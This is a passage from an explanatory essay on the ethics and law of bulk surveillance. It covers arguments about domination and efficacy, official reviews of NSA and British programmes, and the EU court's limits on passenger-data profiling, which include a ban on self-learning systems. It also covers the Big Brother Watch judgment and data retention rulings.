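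Sorell himself objects to bulk collection on other grounds. He borrows the philosopher Philip Pettit's idea of domination, which means having the power to interfere in someone's choices with impunity, even without using it. For example, a slave whose owner is too busy to give orders is still not free. Sorell thinks the NSA dominated the small number of Americans whom its searches might link to a terrorist, because secrecy prevented even legislators with security clearance from supervising the agency properly.

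His estimate may be too low, because an official with unsupervised access could look up anyone in the database. In any case, the objection applies to records that nobody has read. It would be weaker if an independent body had to approve each search.

### Whether bulk collection worked

Collecting data from everyone is hard to justify if it achieves little. Robbins and Henschke wanted governments to report how often bulk collection had prevented terrorism, so that citizens could weigh the benefit against the loss of privacy. They noted that the examples the NSA had recently given Congress did not clearly show that bulk collection had prevented attacks in liberal democracies.

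Sorell calls the results of bulk data collection meagre for its scale. According to press reports, the NSA gathered as many as 25 billion records of device locations in April 2012 alone. The United States made only 64 arrests linked to Islamic State in 2014 and 2015, and it is not known how many depended on bulk data. Arrests are an incomplete measure, though, because an agency may also use the data to clear a suspect or warn an ally.

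Official reviews have reached different conclusions about different programmes. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a US government watchdog, examined the NSA's collection of domestic phone records in 2014. It found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counter-terrorism investigation. In one case the records arguably helped to identify an unknown suspect, but he was not planning an attack and the FBI might have found him anyway. The NSA stopped collecting the records in November 2015, after Congress changed the law.

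David Anderson, then Britain's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, concluded in a 2016 review that there was a proven operational case for bulk interception. Sorell reports that Anderson heard evidence that it helped discover targets and respond to cyberattacks. Anderson's team could read secret documents behind nearly 60 cases, which makes the review more informative than a minister's assurance. But the agencies had supplied the cases, so the review is better evidence that bulk interception sometimes works than of how often it works.

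The two reviews are compatible because the agencies had different alternatives. The FBI could get a suspect's phone records from an American company with a targeted order, so the bulk programme added little. British agencies have no such power over a phone company in Syria. The success of one programme is therefore weak evidence for another, and a government should have to show that each one works.

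An error rate is available for the automated checks on air passengers. In 2018 and 2019, human reviewers rejected at least five out of every six people whom the checks had picked out. The checks still did far better than the search for plotters in the earlier example, where only one alarm in a thousand was correct, partly because they also look for people already on wanted lists. But the rest were only people whom a reviewer thought worth passing on, so some of them may have been innocent too. The Court of Justice still considered the system useful because it had identified some dangerous passengers, but said its suitability depended essentially on the human review working properly.

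### The ruling on passenger data

The Court of Justice upheld the directive by interpreting it narrowly. States may collect the records of all passengers on flights between the EU and other countries. They may include all flights within the EU only for a limited time, and only when they face a genuine terrorist threat that is present or foreseeable. Otherwise they must select particular routes, travel patterns or airports within the EU and have grounds for choosing them. In *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU's highest court* (2022), EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, regretted that the court had upheld the directive at all.

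The ruling is stricter about singling people out. Officials may compare the records with databases of wanted people or objects, or with criteria that the directive calls "pre-determined". The Court of Justice held that this term excludes self-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weights "without human intervention or review". It added that the opacity of AI might make it impossible to understand why a program had picked someone out. Human review could then become pointless, and the passenger might be unable to show a court that the program had discriminated against her.

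This reasoning is very close to Robbins's, but the scope of the ban is not entirely clear. If an agency trained a neural network once, approved it and never let it change, the network might fall outside the court's description of a self-learning system. Yet the passenger still could not find out why it had picked her. The court's reasons, like Robbins's argument, therefore support a ban on opaque criteria better than a ban on learned ones.

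An official must review every match individually, using objective criteria, and may pass it on only if something supports a reasonable suspicion of terrorism or serious crime. The Court of Justice also required the pre-determined criteria to take account of facts in the passenger's favour. The authorities must prefer the reviewer's conclusion to the automated result when the two differ. These requirements are more specific than Article 22 of the GDPR because they define what the reviewer has to find.

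The authorities do not have to tell the woman who flew to Istanbul the exact criteria while they are dealing with her case. But she must be able to understand how the criteria work well enough to decide whether to go to court. If she does, the court must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence. She must be able to examine them too, unless her access would threaten state security.

The state may keep every passenger's record for six months. According to the Court of Justice, it may keep a record longer, for up to five years, only if there is objective evidence that the passenger may pose a risk of terrorism or serious crime connected with air travel. Keeping every passenger's record for five years is unlawful, because nothing connects most passengers with the crimes that the system is meant to fight.

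Officials who want to look at a person's record again after the first check need new circumstances to justify it and, except in an emergency, prior approval from a court or an independent authority. The Court of Justice also ruled out using the records for purposes that the directive does not list, such as the general monitoring work of the intelligence services.

### Big Brother Watch

A year earlier, the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg had ruled on the British interception that Snowden revealed. It is not an EU court, and its judgments bind Britain. According to 11KBW's *Judgment given by Grand Chamber of ECtHR in Big Brother Watch* (2021), a summary from the chambers of one of the government's barristers, the court held that bulk interception can in principle be compatible with human rights. States have wide discretion over what kind of system they need, but less over its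 safeguards.

*UK surveillance regime* (2021), a press release from the European Court of Human Rights, reports that the judges unanimously found that Britain's interception system had violated the right to privacy. The judgment, *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom*, treats the intrusion as increasing with each stage and demands "end-to-end safeguards". Britain's safeguards were inadequate because nobody independent had authorised the interception, warrant applications did not list the categories of search terms, and analysts could use search terms linked to a particular person without first getting approval inside the agency.

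The last of these faults is closest to Robbins's concern, because such a search singles out one person. But approval is a weaker safeguard than a requirement to state reasonable suspicion, since a manager could approve a search on weak grounds. The Information Law and Policy Centre's *Not So Grand* (2021) also criticises the judgment for no longer treating access to data as "a separate and further interference" with privacy. If access is only a later stage of one process, a government may more easily argue that its reasons for the whole programme also justify a search for one person. The EU court avoided this problem for air passengers by requiring new grounds for later access to their data.

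### Phone and internet records

Governments can also order companies to keep data. Robbins objects that if the data is essential to national security, the state should not leave it with companies that have commercial aims, and if it isn't essential, the state should not force them to keep it. But a good reason to leave even important data with a phone company is that officials then have to ask for each record, and the law can require them to convince a judge first. Robbins says that if the company cannot refuse, this changes the procedure but not the outcome. It may change the outcome, however, if the judge turns down weak requests.

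In 2014 the Court of Justice struck down an EU directive that had required phone and internet companies to keep everyone's communications records for six months to two years. Its later rulings let a state order general retention when it faces a serious threat to national security that is genuine and present or foreseeable. The order must be limited in time and open to review by a court or an independent body. The rules for retaining internet addresses are looser. In criminal investigations, the police can generally see only the records of people they suspect of involvement in a serious crime, but in terrorism cases the Court allows access to other people's data if there is objective evidence that it would help.

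The European Commission consulted on a new data retention law in 2025. If such a law made companies keep everyone's call and location records for a year to fight ordinary crime, it would face the same objection as the five-year rule for passengers, which is that the state could not say what connected most of those people with any crime.
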